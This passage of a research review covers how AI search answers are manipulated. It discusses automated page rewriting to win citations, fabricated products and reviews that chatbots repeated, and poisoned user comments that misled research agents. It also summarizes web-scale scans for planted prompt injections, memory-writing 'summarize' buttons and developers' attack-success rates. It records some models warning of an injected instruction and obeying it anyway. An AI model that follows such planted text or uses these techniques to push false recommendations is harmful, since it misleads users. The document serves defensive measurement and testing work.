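One cause is that the engines write new queries every time. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice on one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, saw similar instability in ChatGPT's web version. They asked 80 questions 20 times each under two model settings. More than 40% of the pages retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and fewer than 10% appeared in 14 or more. Websites recurred more consistently than individual pages.

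The amount of searching also depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 in its Thinking mode, which searches repeatedly like a search agent, sent 11.8 queries per question and retrieved about 74 pages. GPT-5.5 in its faster Instant mode sent 1.5 queries and retrieved about 23 pages. The comparison is rough because the Thinking runs covered fewer questions, but a page has many more chances of being found when a model searches that much. Because results vary this much, a publisher who checks only one answer before editing a page and one after can easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

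### Why automated rewriting still reports large gains

Two newer methods reportedly work much better than the hand-picked edits. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoGEO, which learns an engine's preferences from its answers. A language model compares a page that took up a lot of an answer with one that took up little, and explains the difference. AutoGEO then merges thousands of these explanations into a list of rules, and a model rewrites pages to follow them. When Gemini answered research questions, rewriting a page raised its visibility from 20.2% to 43.8%. On the 2023 question set, it rose from 19.4% to 34.9%.

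Wu and colleagues also checked whether the rewritten pages made the answers worse. On the research questions, most quality measures stayed level or improved slightly. The main exception was Claude, whose answers fell from 96.5% to 85.0% on a measure of faithfulness to their sources. Two adversarial methods that inserted instructions into the page reached about 31% visibility with Gemini, well below AutoGEO.

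*Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) presents FeatGEO, a method that adjusts 13 features of a page, such as the density of statistics, the number of headings and the plainness of the language. A search program tries different settings for these features, and a language model writes a page for each. The program then gives each page to an answer engine along with five retrieved pages, and keeps the settings that do best. Compared with an unoptimized page, visibility rose by 37% with GPT-4o-mini, 73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 96% with Qwen-plus. These percentages differ mainly because the unoptimized page's visibility varied between engines, and the absolute gains were all between 5 and 6.5 percentage points.

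FeatGEO's test pages were adverts written from a template that calls for impressive statistics and authentic-sounding quotes about a brand suggested by a model. Its gains are therefore evidence about the effect of fabricated statistics and quotes at least as much as about the effect of honest optimization.

Several design differences help explain why these gains differ from the negative results. The most important is that both methods always give the model the page. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) divides visibility into exposure (whether the model reads the page) and selection (whether it then cites it), and an edit can improve one while damaging the other. If an edit lowers the chance that the model reads a page from 60% to 45%, but raises the chance that it then cites the page from 40% to 50%, the overall chance of a citation falls from 24% to 22.5%.

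Kim and colleagues saw something like this when they ran AutoGEO through their whole pipeline. The share of its pages in BM25's top 20 fell from 58% to 37%, and the citation rate fell from 50% to 39%. AutoGEO tends to make pages much longer, which dilutes the words that people search for. With a ranker that compares meanings, the share in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%, so the damage depends heavily on the ranker. Liu and Xu acknowledge that their gains apply only to pages the engine has already retrieved.

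The results also depend on how citations are scored. AutoGEO and FeatGEO are designed to increase a page's share of the words in the answer, and a page that covers more of the subject gives the model more to write about. Puerto and colleagues measured how early the citation appeared, and Kim and colleagues measured whether the page was cited at all. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and Xu compared their pages with equally long pages of neutral filler, the control that made the older gains disappear.

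Results also depend on the original text. Liu and Xu applied AutoGEO and the nine edits from 2023 to machine-written adverts, and each lowered visibility on all three engines. On human-written pages, the same methods raised visibility from 18.7% to 19.7% on average, and AutoGEO alone raised it to 22.9%. They argue that rewriting helps pages with gaps in structure or style but only disturbs pages that are already fluent. If so, the benefit should shrink as more of the web becomes machine-written.

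Finally, both automated methods learn from the engine that will evaluate their output, whereas the 2023 edits were the same for every engine. Wu and colleagues found that rules learned from Gemini also helped with GPT and Claude, but less than rules learned from those models. Some of the gain therefore comes from fitting one engine, and a publisher would have to repeat the learning as that engine changed.

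There is fairly good evidence that rewriting a page can increase its share of the answer when the model is already reading that page. The evidence that rewriting increases a page's citations from a live engine is much weaker.

### Optimized pages in a test environment

For someone building a projected search environment, honest optimization matters more for its effect on retrieval than for its effect on the model's preference between writing styles. A title that matches the model's queries can bring one page into the results and push another out, even if the model shows no preference for how either is written. A tester who adds synthetic pages to a fixed list of results will miss this effect. The environment needs a searchable collection, a realistic ranker and a model that writes its own queries.

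The synthetic pages also need to compete as real publishers' pages would. Model-generated text that is simply on the right topic may rank too low to matter, unlike Yu and colleagues' digests of pages that already ranked highly. A tester could simulate a future web more closely by writing some of the harmless pages so that their titles and opening paragraphs directly answer likely questions.

Whether this makes the answers worse depends on which pages drop out. Most GEO studies focus on the optimized page rather than the pages it displaces. The user loses little if one accurate page replaces another, but if a supplier's well-optimized product page replaces an independent review, the answer may become less useful even if it contains no false statements. A test should therefore record which sources disappear as well as how accurate the answers are.

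Testers also have to allow for engines retrieving different pages from run to run. When two fifths of the retrieved pages appear in only one run out of 20, running each question once reveals little about the effect of adding a page. Repeated runs in the clean condition show how much the sources vary without the added page and which brands the model names from its training data. Without these runs, a tester could attribute a recommendation to an optimized page when the model would have made it anyway.

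## Fake reviews, experts and products written for AI readers

The methods that help an honest page get cited work just as well for a false one. A seller can give an invented product a clear title and a direct summary, then add made-up reviews, test results and experts. The page reads like an honest one that praises a product. A filter that looks for instructions to the model would find none, because fabricated evidence doesn't contain any. To catch the page, a system would have to detect that the claim is false or that the people making it do not exist.

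### A fitness tracker that did not exist

On March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how little work this can take. Its annual consumer-rights program, the 315 Gala, exposes dishonest business practices, and its 2026 targets included GEO. In CCTV's account, reproduced in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, an unnamed industry insider bought software called the Liqing GEO Optimization System online. He made up a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, with absurd features such as quantum-entanglement sensors and black-hole-level battery life. The software wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented customer feedback and a claim that the tracker ranked first in the industry, and posted two of them to accounts he had prepared.

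Two hours later, he asked an AI model what the Apollo-9 was like. The model drew on an article the software had posted that morning. It praised the tracker's health monitoring, repeated the nonsense about the sensors and battery, and concluded that the tracker suited older people and health enthusiasts.

The insider then posted 11 articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and one user review. This time he asked for smart health wristband recommendations without naming the product. Two models put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

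CCTV did not name the models or say how many others the insider tried, so the demonstration doesn't show how often this works. It is good evidence that it can work, because the insider had invented the Apollo-9 and the models had no other source for it. Chinese media call the practice "poisoning" AI (World Internet Conference, 2026). The term also covers tampering with a model's training data, but two hours is far too short for that, so the first model must have found the article by searching.

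The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still got the false recommendation a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots have since started telling people that the Apollo-9 is not a real product.

### The trade after the broadcast

Three months later, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the trade had never stopped and that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Some sellers had changed their wording, from offering to make a model recommend a product to offering "source management" and a more accurate understanding of the brand.

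Wang Dingtao, who follows the business for an industry alliance in Beijing, described a typical job to the newspaper. The seller asks the AI systems about a type of product, publishes material about the client, and asks again. If the client's brand now appears with the expected description, the job is basically done.

Many of the buyers are small or new brands that AI systems would otherwise be unlikely to mention. Health products, functional appliances and cosmetics are common because margins are high and industry standards are immature. But sellers also target crowded markets. Beijing Youth Daily describes an obscure brand of baijiu, a Chinese grain liquor, that used small websites to claim the highest overall score, ahead of the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye. Several AI platforms then listed it among the top ten brands.

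Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, warned the newspaper about "synthetic consensus". Models retrieve and cite AI-written promotion, and other pages copy it, until a claim from one source seems to have many independent ones. This is hard to prove because each article may look like ordinary marketing, and an AI system that gives a manipulated answer today may give a normal one tomorrow.

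Nobody seems to know how big the business is. The Star cites an estimate that China's GEO industry was worth almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites a forecast that the GEO market will grow 33% a year to $7.3 billion in 2031, which implies a much smaller market today. Both figures cover all GEO, not just fabricated evidence. Sellers' promises about results also call for caution. A GEO executive told Caixin Global that vendors guarantee listed companies that 80% to 90% of investors who ask AI about a company's earnings will see the tailored version.

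### An invented concept in ten AI search tools

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues tested the same weakness in a more controlled way. The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, put 120 questions to ten AI search tools and recorded which websites the answers cited. On average, ordinary users could publish on eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites.

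They then posted 27 articles on nine popular publishing platforms, one per platform on each of three topics:

- an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", with a white paper from a nonexistent institute
- an invented ergonomic keyboard, with results from a nonexistent testing lab
- the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, with a statistic from a nonexistent research firm

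Each article contained markers, invented names and numbers that the researchers could recognize in an answer. They asked every tool about the three topics every day for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

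The percentages are inflated because they exclude tools that never cited an article and include the rest only from the day they first cited one. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker.

Chatbots sometimes cited an article without repeating its false claim. For the invented concept, Perplexity cited an article in 37% of the counted answers but never repeated a marker, while ByteDance's chatbot Doubao repeated one in 66%. Repeating a marker does not necessarily mean endorsing the claim, because an answer that quoted a figure to question it would also count.

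*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported that the other topics mostly didn't get into answers. That is true of the keyboard and the programmers, but Liu and colleagues also ran a follow-up with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a TV show and a photography project. They posted three articles on each, and nine of the ten appeared in answers, each on at least three tools. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited one of the articles and 28.8% repeated a marker. The one topic that failed was a scented storage box whose name the tools seem to have misread.

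So inventing things usually did work. The weakest results in the follow-up were for the three household or consumer products: the box, a smart-home device and a toy. The keyboard also did poorly, but four products are too few to establish a pattern.

The platform an article appeared on seemed to matter more than the number of articles. In five paired tests about little-known travel destinations, the article on a frequently cited platform always showed up before the one on a rarely cited platform. In the weakest case, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week. This helps explain why false pages did so much better here than in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where only their wording could get them into the results.

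One tool, DeepSeek, cited none of the articles on the three original topics or the ten in the follow-up. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek grades its sources, ranking government sites and central media highest and classing unlicensed personal accounts as high risk. This grading could explain why DeepSeek cited none of the articles, but nobody has tested whether it does.

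Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing the invented concept for the remaining four days of the test.

The researchers also bought the service from a GEO vendor. For $14, the vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes to promote an invented scientific imaging method. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. The purchase shows that a buyer needs little money and no technical skill, though a single purchase can't show how often such services succeed.

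### Adding text to pages that agents already read

A seller may not need a new page to reach AI readers. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines how adding a recommendation to an existing discussion might affect deep-research agents. These are search agents that run many searches and write a long report with citations.

Running many searches may not protect an agent from a single bad page. When the researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, differently worded questions about the same topic often led to the same pages. One video came up for 11 different questions comparing products. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where users write or upload the content. More than half of these pages came from Reddit.

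Among commercial agents, user-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in those from OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers could see only the pages these two agents cited, so both may have read others.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the attack to avoid putting false claims on the live web. Their software intercepted the open-source agents' search results and, whenever a chosen page came up, added to its short excerpt about 13 words recommending an invented product or business.

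| Agent | Agent received the altered page | Report named the invented item | Named it, if the agent received the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The first column measures placement. Agents that received the altered page named the invented item in about a third to half of their reports. When the researchers added a longer passage to full Reddit threads, the passage made up less than 4% of the retrieved text, but agents that received it named the item in 30% to 53% of their reports.

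The simulation favors the attacker in some ways. The excerpt included the added words every time the page came up, whereas a real search engine might take a while to index a new comment or might choose a different excerpt, and moderators might delete the comment first. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the researchers always put the text at the end, where an agent is most likely to miss it in a long thread.

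They also tried some defenses. Blocking all user-generated sites stops the attack but also removes honest advice. In a test with Co-STORM, this lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers doubt that their scoring would detect the loss of first-hand experience. Another defense catches some older attacks by looking for unnatural text. Here it made the real comments look more suspicious than the planted recommendations, which were more fluent.

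### How much an information gap matters

An information gap is a subject that few or no reliable web pages cover. It can help a false claim because the page making it has little competition for a place in the search results, and once the model has that page, nothing else in the results contradicts it.

Bixonimania, an invented eye condition, shows how strong the effect can be. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues described it in fake scientific papers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said that the listed authors belonged to a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and that the text stated that the entire paper was made up. Chatbots still presented the condition as real. The false information may have reached them through training rather than search, but either way there were no genuine papers on bixonimania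 to compare with the fake ones. NDTV's *Researchers Invented a Fake Eye Condition* reports that people missed the clues too, as researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the fake papers in a journal article.

The evidence that good coverage protects a topic is weaker. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the false statistic about junior programmers competed with years of real discussion and rarely appeared in answers. But the invented keyboard appeared almost as rarely, even though nobody else had written about it. This may be because someone who asks what the Cactus Gravity Protocol is can only get an answer based on the fake articles, while someone who asks which keyboard to buy can get one based on real keyboards. The researchers say they cannot isolate a cause, because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

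On weight-loss supplements, Zhang and colleagues' agents never received an altered page, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominated the results. The researchers then gave Co-STORM 460 questions about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. It received altered text for 21.5% of these questions and named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. This is consistent with an information gap, but the questions were adapted from Reddit posts, which probably made Reddit pages more likely to come up.

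Even when agents received a page promoting an invented product, how often they named the product varied by topic. They named an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. If so, a model's general knowledge gives some protection regardless of how many good pages are in the results.

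Fake or undeserving entries also got into recommendations for fitness trackers, Chinese liquor and brunch restaurants, although all three are widely reviewed. A list can always take another item, and a hundred honest reviews of real trackers would not contradict a claim about the Apollo-9. Protection may depend on whether reliable sources address the particular claim, rather than on how many cover the general topic.

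The later corrections fit this explanation. Chatbots began to reject the Apollo-9 after news reports exposed it, and NDTV says their answers about bixonimania changed after Osmanovic Thunström wrote about her experiment. In both cases, the web by then had pages directly contradicting the false claim. The chatbot companies may also have fixed these well-publicized errors by hand.

None of these studies took one false claim and varied only the number of reliable pages contradicting it, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the cases show that a tester's choice of questions can make a model look safer or more vulnerable than it is. Questions that name an invented thing probably exaggerate the danger, since few people ask about a product they have never heard of. Questions with well-documented answers, like those Yu and colleagues used, may hide it, because people shopping for a new or obscure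 product may find only the seller's claims about it.

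## Instructions planted on web pages for AI systems to follow

Unlike a fake review, which has to convince the model, a planted instruction gives it a command. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this technique in 2023, but for some time afterwards evidence of its use on ordinary web pages was mostly anecdotal. Security researchers have since searched for planted instructions on a large scale and found them on very few pages. Site owners had put most of them there to disrupt, detect or turn away scrapers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Attempts to change what an assistant tells its user were much rarer.

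### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. That half covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions from earlier research and reports, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and used software to check every page for all of them.

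The search produced 27,860 matches, but 57% were false alarms because tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand, except for those in headers, the technical lines that a server sends before the page. They accepted every header match because such a phrase has no ordinary reason to be there. That left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages. Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, supplied another 3,312 instances, for a total of 15,387 on 11,722 pages.

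A rate can be calculated only for Common Crawl, because the other two services returned only pages that matched the phrases. The Common Crawl search found 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion, or about 8 per million. These pages were on 285 hosts, or one host in 87,000.

At that rate, a tester who saved 100,000 random pages would expect to find fewer than one with a planted instruction. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT retrieved 26 pages per question, so if those pages were a random sample of the web, about one question in 4,800 would retrieve a page with a planted instruction. Search results aren't a random sample, so the actual rate could be lower or higher. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains, which should reduce the exposure of an assistant that favors well-known sites. But rates were higher on some popular job and shopping sites, and people often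 ask assistants about products. Anyone who wants to influence an answer will also try to get their page into the search results.

Most of the instances repeat a small set of wordings. The researchers grouped near-identical wordings into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the instances. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, occurs 3,504 times. Another occurs on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study, and almost always once per host. That looks more like the work of one operator or a default setting in shared software than a thousand separate decisions. By contrast, a single host had 2,180 instances.

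### Why a phrase search undercounts

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their search for fixed phrases misses unusual wording, disguised text and most instructions in other languages. Common Crawl also leaves out most of social media. It stores a page as the server sent it, so the search would miss an instruction that a script assembles in the visitor's browser. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has found a page that assembles an instruction this way. A site that gives AI agents a separate version, as Time does with its ads, may also not show that version to Common Crawl.

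Nobody knows how large the gap is. Measuring it would be hard because, at the observed rate, a person would have to read about 124,000 random pages to find one instance.

The choice of search phrases also affects which kinds of instructions are found. Khodayari and colleagues searched largely for direct orders, which may partly explain why 99% of the instances they found try to replace the model's task outright. The figure is therefore limited evidence that people who plant instructions prefer direct orders to subtle persuasion. A page that gave an assistant a plausible reason to favor one supplier would probably not have matched the search. OpenAI says the most effective recent attacks resemble social engineering, and a phrase search is likely to miss text of that kind.

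### What the instructions ask for

The researchers sorted the instances by purpose. Some have more than one, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect copyright or personal data | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
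| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive instructions demand useless output, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Only 157 instances try to make the system run a harmful command. The protective instructions forbid AI companies to train on a page or reuse someone's personal details, and some site owners add a demand for nonsense to the copyright notice. Bot-detection instructions are common in sign-up forms, forums and job applications. They ask an AI system to include a phrase in its reply that a person would have no reason to write.

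A copyright notice or a bot test is not adversarial content, because its author does not mean to turn an assistant against its user. Instructions meant to disrupt AI systems are harder to classify. The site owner may be targeting a scraper, but a person who asks an assistant to summarize the page could get random numbers instead.

Reputation manipulation matters most for search and makes up 10% of the instances. In this category, 1,040 instances promote a product or content, 542 are demands that the AI system cite the page, 502 are requests for a positive review, and 48 promote a job candidate to hiring software. Almost all the demands for citation come from one site that repeats the same text on 540 pages, and without that site the category would shrink by a third. Even if all 1,257 pages with reputation manipulation came from Common Crawl, they would make up only about one in a million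 of its pages.

### Mostly out of sight

About 70% of the instances are in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Just over half are in headers, and the rest of this group are in code comments, data meant for search engines and other metadata. An assistant given only a page's visible text would not receive these instances.

The other 4,608 instances are in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, they could see only 236 of the instructions. Styling hid 2,703 from human readers, and 1,583 were no longer on the pages. Most of the remaining pages would not load.

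Older copies in the Internet Archive suggest that many instructions last a long time. Among the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy, 93% already had an instruction three months earlier and 66% had one a year earlier. These figures overstate how long a typical instruction lasts, because the researchers started with pages that still had one in October 2025 and missed any that had been removed earlier. A third of the instructions in page elements were gone by January, some because a job listing had closed or a form had changed.

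Site operators placed about 80% of the instances. Comments and other user posts account for only 1.4%. Zhang and colleagues' scenario, in which someone adds a recommendation to a discussion that agents already read, is therefore rare in this data. One reason may be that the archive covers little social media.

### How often models comply

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different instructions by asking 13 models to summarize a page where each one had appeared. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 runs. The researchers read every response to check whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarizing.

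| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models had the highest rate, 8% on plain text. The other groups of models had plain-text rates between 2.4% and 3.4%. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-mini, followed an instruction in 5 of their 800 runs across all four forms.

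The researchers think that page structure helps because it shows the model that an instruction is in a comment or a hidden element, whereas in plain text the same words look like part of the article. The rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because these inputs were too long for some models. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rates to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses. Even these may be too low, since the small models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the most likely to comply. The snapshot is a better comparison because it rarely caused failures, and models still followed the instruction less than a third as often as they did in plain text.

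The plain-text figure may be too low as well. Reducing a page to text normally deletes headers and comments, along with any instructions in them. If some of the 100 instructions were deleted this way, the models followed more than 3.9% of those they received.

Closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of their runs and small models in 4.8%. In six runs, the model warned the user about the instruction and then followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

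These rates and the number of pages give a very rough idea of the current risk. If one question in 4,800 brings up a planted instruction and the model follows 3% of them, the instruction succeeds in about one question in 160,000.

That estimate depends on weak instructions. Most were fixed text not adapted to any particular model, and many asked for something absurd, such as random numbers. A request to describe a company favorably fits into a summary much more easily. The published rates combine instructions of all purposes, so they do not show how often models followed the promotional ones. The experiment also gave the model one page at a time, whereas a search agent compares many pages and can run another search.

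### Other scans of the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own scans of Common Crawl. Software searched for phrases typical of such instructions, Google's Gemini model judged the intent of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Google found pranks, such as requests for a different tone of voice, and requests for AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. Other instructions promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away. One sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

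Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some that would delete the files on a user's computer. They were crude, and most seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Hardly anyone used the advanced methods researchers had published. Some of the promotional instructions were more elaborate, including one apparently written by an automated SEO tool.

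The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google sees this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. But it published no counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also doesn't collect the same pages every month, which could explain some of the increase.

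The security company Forcepoint published a similar investigation in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found instructions that tried to make agents with access to payments send money, and one widely distributed text that may have been a test of which AI systems would respond. Neither company saw evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thinks that shared templates on several domains point to organized tools.

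Palo Alto Networks had described a more threatening mix of instructions in March 2026, based on detections by its Unit 42 research team. The company gave percentages but no total number of pages. Demands for irrelevant output were again the most common, at 28.6%. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, attempts to get past AI content moderation 9.5%, and attempts to trigger unauthorized payments 6.2%. Another 8.1% tried to promote a site in AI recommendations, including one on a phishing site that posed as a betting company's official site.

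These proportions differ greatly from those of Khodayari and colleagues, who found that harmful commands made up about 1% of instances. Palo Alto Networks classed 37.8% of its cases as visible text, while only 1.5% of Khodayari and colleagues' instances were visible on the page. The categories do not match exactly, but the results probably differ mainly because the teams looked in different places. A security company's monitoring is likely to pick up more suspicious sites than a general archive, and half of Khodayari and colleagues' instances were in headers, which visitors don't see.

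In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. This shows more effort than the pranks in Google's scan, but Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real ad checker.

The company's report also shows why automatic counts need human review. It begins by telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them, which is itself a planted instruction, though a protective one.

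### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) provides the clearest evidence that ordinary businesses use instructions to influence recommendations. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries. One of the businesses was a security vendor.

The companies put the prompts behind buttons that offer to summarize a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant has a memory feature and complies, its answers in later conversations may favor the company. Some of the prompts included entire passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember.

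Free tools and website plugins make such buttons easy to add, and their makers advertise them as a way to get more citations in AI answers. Several of the prompts involved health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do more damage than one about recipes.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says that the effect varies between assistants and has changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. Its figures can't be compared with those from Common Crawl, because Microsoft looked at links in emails rather than a sample of web pages.

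The method differs from a planted instruction that a search agent finds by itself in that the user has to click, and the text then arrives as the user's own message. Training a model not to follow instructions on web pages would not necessarily stop it, because the model is supposed to do what the user asks. Once the preference is in memory, it can affect later searches even if no page in them contains anything suspicious. A test that starts every question with an empty memory would miss this effect.

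### What developers report about their own models

AI developers test their models against planted instructions and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The attacks in these tests are designed to succeed, so they are harder to resist than most of those on the web, but their success rates against recent models are still low.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
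|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser use, without added safeguards | 0.68% (1 of 148) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use | 0% (129 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% |

The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the model's system card, Anthropic says resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its tests of the model as an agent. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but the true rate could be above zero. If each attack had a 2.3% chance of working, all 129 would fail about one time in 20 (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). There was a single success against Mythos Preview, and that difference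 is too small to show that Opus 5 is more resistant.

The improvement over older models is much clearer. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that in tests where the model operates a computer, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.43% against Mythos Preview. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls that model its most robust to date on an external benchmark of planted instructions. All these results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

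OpenAI's tests cover emails, uploaded files, code and the output of other software as well as web pages, so they do not give a separate rate for browsing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average attack success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for the three GPT-5.6 models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks, so 2.87% succeeded. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol and that it tested Astra in realistic browsing settings.

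Instructions in outside material remain a bigger problem for these models than attacks typed by the user. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. Its failure rate on indirect attacks, which come through outside material, was 75 times as high, although the two sets of tests may not have been equally difficult.

OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 2.0% look similar, but they measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of attempts that succeed. Anthropic's is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

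1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 3.77% and *k* at 15, the result is 44%. This is not an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, because real attempts are not independent: attacks succeed easily on some tasks and never on others. The calculation does show why a comparison needs the number of attempts as well as the percentage. The number of attempts also matters outside the laboratory, where someone who controls a page can keep changing the instruction until it works.

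The evidence for Google's models is thinner. Google says in its report on the web scans that its security testers constantly attack Gemini, but gives no success rate. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes results from one benchmark on which Gemini models were the most vulnerable of 14 models, with attack success rates of up to 75.6% after 100 attempts. A competitor published that comparison, and it predates Gemini 4.

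All the developers' figures above cover planted instructions, not fabricated evidence, so a model could resist every attack in these tests and still recommend the invented Apollo-9 fitness tracker.

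## What search engines and filters remove before the model reads

Search engines and filters can exclude a manipulated page before any model reads it. Tests that give the page directly to the model skip these stages, so they measure only the model and not the whole search product.

### Where a page can be stopped

- Crawling: the search company's software chooses which pages to fetch. It may never receive text that a site sends only to certain visitors.
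- Indexing: the company chooses which fetched pages to keep. Perplexity used this stage to keep out Time's adverts for AI agents.
- Ranking: only the top few pages reach the model. A page on an obscure site can drop out here without anyone judging what it says.
- Text extraction: software reduces the page to plain text, which removes many planted instructions but also the clues that the remaining ones were hidden from human readers.
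- A separate check: another program, often a small language model, reads the text and removes or demotes anything suspicious.

Each stage handles only what the earlier ones let through, so the pass rates multiply. If half of all manipulated pages get into the index, a tenth of those rank high enough, and the check misses half of the ones that do, the model receives 2.5% of all manipulated pages.

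### Old-style search spam

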